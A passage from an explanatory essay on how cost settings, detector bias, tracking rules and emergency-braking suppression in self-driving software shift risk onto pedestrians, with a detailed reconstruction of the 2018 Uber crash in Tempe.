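To see how much the matrix matters, Chan and colleagues ran a trained segmentation network, DeepLabv3+, on the Cityscapes validation images and varied only the costs used to turn its probabilities into labels. The robotistic matrix gave every confusion the same cost. An "altruistic" matrix set the cost of mistaking a person for drivable road at 1,000 and the cost of mistaking a building or other fixed object for road at 10. An "egoistic" matrix, meant to favour whoever is inside the car, swapped those two figures.

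They measured recall, the share of person pixels that the network labelled as person, and precision, the share of pixels labelled as person that belonged to one. The street and sidewalk regions are the parts of the image where those surfaces usually appear.

| Matrix | Recall, street | Precision, street | Recall, sidewalk | Precision, sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 99.86% | 39.42% |
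| Robotistic | 94.98% | 89.87% | 93.93% | 88.36% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 54.81% | 95.07% |

With the altruistic costs, the network missed almost no person pixels, but 59 of every 100 pixels that it labelled as person were something else. A car that relied on these labels would brake constantly. With the egoistic costs, the network missed 30 per cent of the person pixels in the street and 45 per cent on the sidewalk. It presumably labelled many of them "building", because overlooking a fixed object was now penalised so heavily that even a faint chance of one was enough to choose that label. Recall for buildings in the street region rose to 99.93 per cent, while precision fell to 15.15 per cent. A car would still try not to hit a person labelled as a building, but it would not expect that person to step into the road.

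These figures are shares of pixels, so a recall of 95 per cent does not mean that the network overlooked one person in 20. Under equal costs, it mostly missed parts of people who were partly hidden behind cars or corners. Chan and colleagues describe the two unequal matrices as *ad hoc*, and they tested one camera network without the lidar, radar or tracking that might have detected what it missed. Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of costs affects recall. With the sensor, training and probabilities held fixed, changing the costs moved recall for people in the street by almost 30 percentage points.

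Giving people absolute priority doesn't avoid the choice. Chan and colleagues consider a strict reading of the German ethics commission's rule that protecting individuals comes before all other utilitarian considerations, under which the software must never mistake a human for anything else. But a network of this type gives every class at least a tiny probability. If the penalty for overlooking a human were unlimited, the software would label every pixel "human" and the car would never start driving.

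### Asking the public for the costs

Between June 2019 and November 2020, Chan and colleagues surveyed the public online about the severity of different confusions, and they had 5,045 answers from 520 people when they wrote up the results. Each participant saw a Cityscapes photograph with one thing highlighted and judged how bad it would be if a self-driving car mistook it for something from another category. They answered on sliders that ran from as bad as mistaking a car for a bus to a million times worse. The survey randomly assigned some participants to imagine themselves as passengers and others as road users outside the car.

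On average, people imagining themselves outside the car rated mistaking a human for drivable road about 324,000 times as bad as the reference mistake, while passengers rated it about 55,000 times as bad. The average was about 447,000 for women and 40,000 for men. Chan and colleagues tested the group differences across the whole matrix by shuffling the participants' group labels a million times. Only 0.52 per cent of the shuffles produced a difference larger than the one between passengers and outsiders, and none produced a difference larger than the one between women and men.

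They then put each group's average costs into a segmentation network and counted the people it overlooked within 46.5 metres and 20.6 metres, which they took as the braking distances at 50 and 30 km/h. They counted a person as overlooked if the network found half or fewer of that person's pixels.

| Source of the costs | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m | Precision for humans |
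|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 534 | 77 | 85.0% |
| Men | 550 | 79 | 85.6% |
| Women | 599 | 81 | 86.0% |
| Road users outside the car | 607 | 82 | 86.2% |
| Equal costs (the usual rule) | 745 | 90 | 88.2% |

The groups who rated overlooking a human as most serious got a network that overlooked more humans, a result hardly any of their members can have intended. This happened because the formula uses only relative costs. Suppose one group rates taking a person for road as 1,000 times as bad as the reference mistake and taking road for a person as 10 times as bad, while another group rates them at 10,000 and 1,000. The second group considers both errors worse, but it rates overlooking a person as only 10 times as bad as a false sighting, compared with 100 times for the first group. Women and outsiders assigned high costs to both errors, which partly cancelled out.

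Using any of the four groups' costs led to fewer overlooked people than the usual rule, but somewhat lower precision. Within the longer distance, the number of overlooked people differed by at most 73 between any two groups, and by 211 between the passengers' costs and equal costs. So switching from equal costs to costs based on any group's opinion made more difference than switching between groups.

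The survey has obvious weaknesses. Participants volunteered, and those who rated its difficulty found it challenging on average. People asked to imagine themselves outside the car looked at photographs taken from inside one. Chan and colleagues also explain that they used such a large scale because the network's labels had shifted gradually only with costs of that size. This suggests that the network's probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, so a cost of 1,000 in the matrix may not correspond to acting on a real chance of one in a thousand. Some of the contributors worked for Volkswagen companies, and the paper's comment from industry is that safety is a property of the whole vehicle, since route planning can make up for some mistakes in perception.

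### A pole with a low damage score

Manufacturers rarely publish costs of this kind, but a recall gives a glimpse of one. On 21 May 2024 a driverless Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it drove into a wooden utility pole. It had no passengers, nobody was hurt, and the car suffered some damage. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator as recall 24E-049, such a collision could happen if four things were true together:

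- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface
- the perception system had assigned the pole "a low damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear

Waymo did not define the damage score in the filing, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs some such estimate because it constantly encounters things it can safely touch, such as leaves, plastic bags and overhanging twigs, and it would keep stopping if it had to avoid them all. But a score like this belongs with the costs in the formula, not with the probabilities. If the score is low enough, better sensors do not help, because the software can detect an object with certainty and still drive the car into it.

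It is harder to tell whether the pole's score reflected a trade-off. Engineers might have accepted low scores for a few solid objects so that the cars would stop less often for litter, or the score for wooden poles might simply have been wrong, which would make it a defect. Waymo did not report the cause of the defect in the space the form provides. The company had updated the software and maps in all 672 affected vehicles by 6 June. The crash required the map error and the other two conditions as well as the score. In a layered system, a bad setting typically goes unnoticed, as it did here, until several protections fail together.

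### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A confusion cost matrix has one entry for "person", so it treats all people alike only if the network recognises them equally well. If the network does, that counts against the claim that these settings affect who bears the risk.

Two papers from 2019 began the search for differences in how well detectors recognize different groups of pedestrians. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 top methods on a standard benchmark missed children more often than adults. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) reports that several models were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin (types 4 to 6 on dermatology's six-point Fitzpatrick scale).

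In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed with a larger test of eight detectors on 8,311 real street images. They labelled the pedestrians by hand for age and gender and took skin-tone labels from an existing dataset. In the paper's first version, detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), repeated that figure and attributed the gap to training images in which most people have light skin. According to a news summary, *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks*, the gap came almost entirely from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet.

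The final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, replaces the 2023 figure. The average miss rates are now 30.15 per cent for light-skinned people and 29.71 per cent for dark-skinned people, a difference of 0.44 points that is not statistically significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors, including RetinaNet, missed light-skinned people significantly more often. But the new result doesn't prove that the miss rates are equal. Only 789 of the labelled pedestrians had dark skin, all of them in one dataset, so the test could fail to detect a real gap of two or three points in a detector that misses 30 per cent of people.

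Li and colleagues found that the detectors missed, on average, 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults. They missed children significantly more often in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Because the data had only 591 labelled children against 19,524 adults, the researchers repeated the comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap remained. The gap was not proportionally smaller for the more accurate detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.12 per cent of adults and 26.57 per cent of children, about five times the rate, whereas the much less accurate PRNet missed 44.69 per cent of adults and 61.25 per cent of children.

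Li and colleagues think size is the likely reason detectors miss children more often than adults. Children cover fewer pixels, and the pedestrians that the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. If that is right, a detector may still find a child later, when the car is closer and has less room to stop. They did not compare children and adults of equal size in the image, so something else about children may also contribute.

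The average gender gap in miss rates was 1.19 percentage points, which was not significant, but this average combined different results for day and night. In daylight the detectors missed men and women at almost equal rates. At night they missed 36.57 per cent of women and 33.20 per cent of men, and the gap was significant for six of the eight detectors.

### How the threshold changes the gap

Whereas Li and colleagues compared groups of people, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, compared postures at different confidence thresholds. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with straight legs close together, who are usually standing still, than for people in mid-stride. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, as those crossing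 in front of a car usually are, than for people seen from behind. Hidden ankles, knees and hips raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 for hidden heads. This matters for someone stepping out from behind a parked car, which can hide the legs but leave the head visible. Leaving out everyone who appeared small in the image barely changed the pattern.

For one detector, CSP, the gap in miss rates between people seen from the side and from behind was 10.1 points at a threshold of 0.25 and 13.6 points at 0.75. Working back from the size of each group, the miss rates were roughly 31 and 21 per cent at the lower threshold, and 60 and 47 per cent at the higher one. Raising the threshold to avoid needless braking would therefore make the detector miss more people in both groups, with a slightly larger increase for the group it already missed more often. The ratio between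 the two miss rates, however, fell from about 1.5 to about 1.3, because the detector missed a large share of both groups at 0.75. The fairer setting depends on whether one cares about the difference or the ratio, and detection theory can't settle that.

Neither team could compare false alarms between groups, because a person who isn't there has no age, skin tone or posture to record. Fairness tests of this kind therefore cover only half of the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Lowering the threshold for everyone is one simple way to reduce a gap in misses, but it causes more unnecessary braking, which these tests would not measure.

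It is uncertain how much of this applies to real cars. The detectors were research models working on single camera images, whereas a car that misses a child in one frame may detect the child in the next, or with lidar. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argued in the King's College London press release that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems and so probably have the same problems, though she acknowledged that manufacturers do not release the details. Li and colleagues also left out many of the hardest cases by labelling only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them.

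The usual benchmark score also counts all misses equally. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing a pedestrian in a distant crowd matters less than missing one directly in front of the car, and proposes separate categories of error. Labeled test data is scarce for some groups. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting traffic signals, found only one public dataset that labels children, elderly people and wheelchair users together. Without such labels, a developer cannot give these groups their own entries in a cost matrix or measure how often the software misses them.

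### When the label describes the person

Some researchers now use general language models to make driving decisions, which adds a different kind of label. Unlike a detector that misses a child for lack of evidence, a language model may have a full description of a pedestrian and still base its decision partly on something that should not matter.

Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, wrote descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added a detail such as gender, religion or disability, and asked four models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped 92 per cent of the time when the description gave no gender, 61 per cent of the time for women and 10 per cent of the time for people described as paralysed. It may have inferred that a paralysed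 person would not step into the road, but all of these pedestrians started to cross in the original footage. Llama-3.1 stopped 95 per cent of the time for "paralysed" and at least 99.6 per cent of the time for every other disability label. GPT-4o, the largest of the four, nearly always stopped. Most of its differences between groups were not significant, and the exceptions were about half a percentage point.

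A second test used photographs and relied on each model's own guess about who was in them. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 per cent of the people it took to have fair skin and for none of those it took to have dark skin. It had judged that stopping was necessary in all of these scenes, so its failure to stop for almost anyone was a bigger fault than the skin-tone gap. The models tested were mostly small, and none is among the best available in late 2026. They answered questions about still images and text rather than driving a car.

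Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing such details before the decision, because the models tended to stop more often without them. Models can also add these details without being asked. When the researchers had a model describe the original scenes, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, and they had to delete those mentions by hand. They had to leave GPT-4o out of the second test because it refused to guess the gender or ethnicity of people in photographs.

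## Object tracking, predicted motion and the 2018 Tempe crash

A single frame cannot show whether a pedestrian at the kerb is waiting or walking into the car's lane, so the car depends on tracking and prediction. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Tracking and prediction errors delayed the car's response for most of that time, and a rule meant to prevent false alarms delayed it for most of the remainder.

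### From detections to a track

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), describes a standard tracker that stores each object's position and velocity, with an estimate of how uncertain both are. When a new frame arrives, the tracker first predicts each object's current position, often by assuming that its velocity has not changed. For someone walking at 1.4 metres a second, it would predict a movement of 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

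The tracker then has to work out which new detection belongs to which object. It puts a *gate* around each predicted position and discards any pairing that falls outside. A detection *z* is inside the gate if

$$(z-\bar z)^{\top}S^{-1}(z-\bar z)\le \tau$$

where z̄ is the predicted measurement, *S* describes how far measurements usually stray from the prediction, and τ is a limit that engineers choose. For a radar that measures distance and bearing, a limit of 9.21 keeps 99 per cent of true matches, provided the model of motion is right. A tighter gate keeps out more stray echoes. It also makes it more likely that a woman who suddenly breaks into a run will fall outside her own gate, so that the tracker treats her as somebody new.

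When several detections fall inside several gates, the simplest method picks the set of pairs with the smallest total distance and treats it as certain. This can swap the identities of two pedestrians who cross paths. Gammelli and colleagues describe other methods that average over the plausible pairings, or that keep competing histories until later frames show which was right. These preserve more of the uncertainty but need more computation.

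Once it has a match, the tracker corrects its estimate, usually with a Kalman filter. In one dimension the correction is

$$\text{new estimate}=\text{prediction}+K\,(\text{measurement}-\text{prediction}),\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_m^2}$$

where σ*ₚ* and σ*ₘ* are the typical errors of the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction is good to 20 centimetres and the measurement to 40, *K* is 0.2, and the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the measurement. This smooths out noise. But a real change of direction looks like noise at first, so a steadier filter is also slower to follow a pedestrian who turns towards the road.

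### What confirmation costs in metres

To screen out stray reflections, tracking software commonly confirms a new track only after *M* detections in the last *N* frames. *M* then works much like a detection threshold. Suppose a detector finds a real pedestrian in 80 per cent of frames, a false echo reappears in the same place in 10 per cent, and each frame is independent of the others. Over five frames, the results would be:

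| Detections required (out of 5) | Real pedestrians confirmed | False echoes confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% |

Requiring three detections instead of two removes about nine in ten of the remaining false tracks, and delays or loses about one real pedestrian in 20. In practice the benefit is smaller, because frames are not independent. A poster of a person appears in every frame, so requiring a third detection does not filter it out.

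The car also keeps moving while its tracker waits for the *M*th detection. At *f* frames a second, that detection arrives at least (*M* − 1)/*f* seconds after the first, and a car at speed *v* travels at least *v*(*M* − 1)/*f* metres in that time. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) gives three to five matched measurements as an example of what its tracker requires. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires five, and the track must also be at least half a second old.

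| Speed | 3 detections at 10 frames a second | 5 detections at 10 frames a second | Half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 2.8 m | 5.6 m | 6.9 m |
| 72 km/h (45 mph) | 4.0 m | 8.0 m | 10.1 m |
| 120 km/h | 6.7 m | 13.3 m | 16.7 m |

The car in the opening example had 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h and needed 16 for braking. Travelling 5.6 metres while the tracker confirms the object does no harm if the other stages are quick. If those stages have already used up the 14 spare metres, the car hits the woman at about 30 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A designer can reduce the danger by letting the car ease off the accelerator for an unconfirmed track, but the night-time highway tracker leaves unconfirmed tracks out of its final output.

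Deleting a track involves a similar choice. When an object disappears from view, the tracker predicts its position from its last known velocity, with growing uncertainty, and deletes the track after a set time. The night-time tracker allows half a second for confirmed tracks and 0.2 seconds for tentative ones. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about three and a half seconds to pass behind a five-metre van, so that tracker would delete her track and have to confirm a new one when she came out. A longer limit would keep her track, but it would also keep the tracks of people who had turned back, and a car might brake for them.

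The tracker in *ModTrack* (2026) counts matched detections and subtracts one for each missed frame instead of resetting the count to zero, so one bad frame removes only a little of the accumulated evidence. Uber's test car lost far more when its software reclassified the object it was tracking.

### Predicting motion from a label

Predicting an object's motion requires an assumption about how it will behave. The racing tracker gives each new object the same velocity as its own car, since rival cars on a track usually go at similar speeds. That assumption would be wrong for a pedestrian on a city street. City software therefore often bases its assumption on the class it has assigned to the object, for example that a vehicle in a lane will probably continue along it and a person at a crosswalk will probably cross. These assumptions are usually right, but their errors put people at risk when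 they move in ways that are unusual for their class.

Two minor collisions in Phoenix show how such an error can recur across a fleet. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software might wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the vehicle towing it. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles. This looks more like a gap in the software than a trade-off, since nobody gained anything from the wrong prediction. Because both cars ran the same type of system, they could make the same rare mistake with the same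 pickup within minutes, which two human drivers would be unlikely to do.

### Tempe: 4.4 seconds of changing labels

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe when a Volvo XC90 SUV hit and killed her. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting but no crosswalk at that point. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

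| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
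| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane and fully in its path |

The software never stopped detecting her for long, but two features of its design made the detections almost useless. First, it assigned each object a likely goal based on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the SUV's path. Second, whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways. After each change it treated her as stationary, and if the new label lasted long enough, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane.

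The software planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer round her on the right. That would have been sensible for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right.

A pedestrian label would have helped only partly. Away from crosswalks, the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing, although it might predict a crossing from their measured velocity if it classified them as pedestrians for long enough. In its fuller description of the design, the NTSB says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not expect them to cross there. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead reports that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, and one sentence in the NTSB's account supports that reading.

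Her recorded positions suggest, as a rough estimate, that the SUV could have stopped in time if the software had kept her position history. At first detection she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the median. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, about 20 feet from the kerb by the NTSB's road measurements, so she had walked about three metres in 1.7 seconds. Projecting that walk forward in a straight line puts her in the SUV's lane when the SUV arrives. The SUV was still 74 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's own gentle braking limits. By the same arithmetic, it could have begun braking as late as about 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped for her within those limits. The simplest motion model in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook would have been enough to predict her path.

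It is debatable whether this was a value judgment or a defect. The NTSB records no reason for discarding the history. Even if a new label meant the old track was unreliable, that would not justify discarding her earlier positions, which did not depend on how the system classified her. The missing goal looks more like a choice. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks and had practiced such encounters in training, and Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber knew that people crossed there and still tested software that did not account for it, which exposed them to a risk that people using crosswalks did not face in the same way.

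### Uber's rule for emergencies

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the bicycle would be in the SUV's path and that steering round it was no longer possible. This counted as an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, or a *jerk* above 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration or deceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch. At the jerk limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the maximum permitted deceleration.

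The software then began action suppression, withholding braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this began. If the hazard was still there after a second, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to the limits. If not, it sounded an alert and started to slow the vehicle gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

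As the NTSB describes the rule, suppression began only when braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash. One second later, a car at 43 mph is almost 20 metres closer, so braking within the limits is even less able to prevent the crash unless the hazard moves away or the prediction changes. A real pedestrian who stayed in the way would therefore almost never have triggered the hard braking that the rule provided for. In the earlier threshold formula, *e* is the share of harm that braking prevents. Uber's rule in effect set *e* to zero whenever a collision was unavoidable, although a slower impact usually does less harm.

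When suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the slowdown may not have begun by the time the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed by about 5 mph since first detecting her, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The crash therefore counts as a miss, even though the system had detected her.

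Uber told investigators that it used the suppression because it was concerned the experimental system would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres for no reason, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The agency's preliminary account, as summarized in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, said the aim was to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* reports employees' allegation that Uber also wanted to give its chief executive an impressive demonstration ride. If Uber and the employees are both right, the same setting served safety and comfort, and its value does not show how much weight Uber gave to each.

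The concern about safety was reasonable, because frequent hard braking is dangerous when other drivers follow too closely, as the blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* points out. In 25 of the 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. The same post suggests requiring more certainty before braking hard when somebody is close behind, and less when the road behind is empty. The threshold would then reflect the danger of a false alarm in the actual situation, whereas Uber used the same delay regardless of the traffic behind. *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, a second post on the same site, accepts a very short delay, like the one a driver needs to recognise a plastic bag, but considers one second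 far too long. How long the delay should be depends on how often the alarms are false, and the NTSB's account does not give that rate.

### Braking in the last 22 metres

A simplified calculation can separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the jerk limit. At 1.2 seconds before impact the SUV was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, and the recorded speeds put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Suppose that braking had begun at that instant, that deceleration had risen at the jerk limit *j* until it reached 7 metres per second squared, and that Herzberg had still been in the way. While deceleration is building, speed and distance after *t* seconds are

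$$v = v_0-\tfrac12 jt^2,\qquad x=v_0t-\tfrac16 jt^3$$

and after that, each further metre takes 14 off the square of the speed, measured in metres a second. The last column below compares the energy of the SUV with its energy in the real crash, which varies with the square of the speed.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact | Energy compared with the real crash |
|---|---|---|
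| What happened | 39 mph | 100% |
| Immediate, jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph | 79% |
| Immediate, jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph | 35% |
| Immediate, no jerk limit | about 17.5 mph | 20% |

Removing the one-second delay, the focus of most discussion of the crash, would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph on its own. With a jerk limit of 5, the SUV would still have reached Herzberg before its brakes got to the permitted maximum. Also raising the limit to 20, the value Uber later adopted, would have reduced the impact speed by another 11 or 12 mph. The higher limit would have helped little with the delay in place, since the delay ended only 0.2 seconds before impact. Because each setting limited the benefit of changing the other, an auditor who examined them separately would have underestimated the effect of both.

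A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply over this range of speeds, so the difference between 39 and 23 mph matters much more than the difference between 39 and 35. The energy figures support the same conclusion, but they are not probabilities of death, which also depend on the person's age and how the vehicle strikes them. Todd Humphreys, an engineer, made a similar estimate after the preliminary report, which put the decision at 1.3 seconds before impact. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes his view that the SUV could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph, which would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving. His estimate assumes 1.3 seconds of braking, but the SUV would have had slightly more time because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance.

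The simplification leaves out some things that would have helped her and some that would not. Police tests found that the SUV could brake at 0.92 times gravity on that road. If it had reached that rate instantly, it would have stopped in 20.7 metres, just short of her, but real brakes take time to build up force. Braking would also have given her longer to get clear. With the higher jerk limit, the SUV would have arrived about a quarter of a second later, giving her time to walk about 40 centimetres further. She was walking to the right, and the damage was slightly to the right of the SUV's centre, so the extra distance might have changed how it struck her, but it probably would not have been enough for her and the bicycle to clear the SUV completely.

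### What other software might have done

The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

For the investigation, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, with different speeds and angles. The car would have warned its driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations it avoided the collision because it arrived after she had passed. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

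These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, whereas the real crash happened at night. The pedestrian function could also prevent or soften collisions only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was going slightly faster than that at 1.4 seconds. But the results have independent support from Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation that recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

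The section on trolley cases proposed rerunning a scene with another setting that a competent engineer could defend. Volvo's simulation comes close to this. Volvo sold its system to ordinary drivers, who presumably would not have tolerated frequent phantom braking, yet it would have braked hard when Uber's software did not. The comparison is inexact because the two systems also differed in their sensors and software.

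The software Uber used when it resumed testing in December 2018 provides a second comparison. It kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had shortened the suppression period in stages, testing the effects, and then removed it. The software could now brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and Uber had raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, after moving its own radars to another frequency.

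Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber had made many changes to the software, including improvements in how it classified objects, so the simulation does not show which change would have saved her. The calculation from her positions suggests that keeping her tracking history would have been enough by itself, and that the emergency settings mattered only because prediction had already failed.

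Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed suppression. If that were true in all conditions, the delay had no benefit and there was no trade-off to settle. But by then the company had improved the rest of the software and was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where a car needs much less distance to stop and fewer situations demand extreme braking. The statement is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms the old system would have produced at 45 mph in Tempe without the delay.

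### The distracted operator

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than any of these settings. It found that she had been distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. Video from inside the SUV shows her looking down for 34 per cent of the time it was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

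The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators in each car to one, and it rarely reviewed the video from its cameras. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, relayed a TechCrunch report that a manager had emailed executives a safety warning days before the crash. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

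This is a serious alternative to an explanation based on software settings. With an attentive operator, the same labels, delay and jerk limit would probably not have led to a death. Uber's rule was also arguably defensible, since the company was testing an unreliable system and had put a person in the car to handle emergencies. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable. It objected to combining suppression with a design that did not brake for an unavoidable crash, after Uber had already removed other protections.

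The choice of settings depended partly on how reliably the operator was expected to catch the system's misses. Suppose engineers accept a certain number of misses because they expect the operator to overlook only one in 100 of them. If the operator instead overlooks about one in three, roughly the share of time the Tempe operator spent looking down, the same settings cause more than 30 times the harm the engineers expected. Uber had some evidence that its operators did not always watch the road. Its checks, though infrequent, found 18 of them breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

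The two explanations also affect each other. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when the failures are rare. Suppressing false alarms smooths a car's ride and makes its mistakes less obvious, which may encourage the inattention that makes the suppression dangerous. The experiment cited by Nadler and colleagues, in which drivers who received more false alarms crashed less, is consistent with this. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB's later overview of its automated-vehicle cases, lists as problems both the difficulty test systems have in predicting how road users will move and the complacency of the people supervising them.

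The settings affected who bore the risk, even if the operator was the main cause of the crash. Needless hard braking would have endangered the operator and the drivers behind, while delayed braking endangered whoever was in front. By suppressing needless hard braking, Uber shifted risk from people in vehicles to people on foot, and relied on the operator to offset the added risk. Herzberg was breaking Arizona law, which required her to give way outside a crosswalk. The law also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road, even one crossing illegally.

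## Rules that stop a car from braking on a detection

Uber's one-second delay was a rule for a test car, but cars on sale also have rules that delay or prevent braking after a sensor detects something. Some require a minimum level of confidence, or require two sensors to agree. Others switch a function off above a certain speed, or exclude objects that the sensors have never detected moving. Most of these rules depend on a driver who can brake when the car does not.

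The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) made Ford's rules public in unusual detail. It covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph without braking, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on selected highways.

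### Different evidence for a chime and for the brakes

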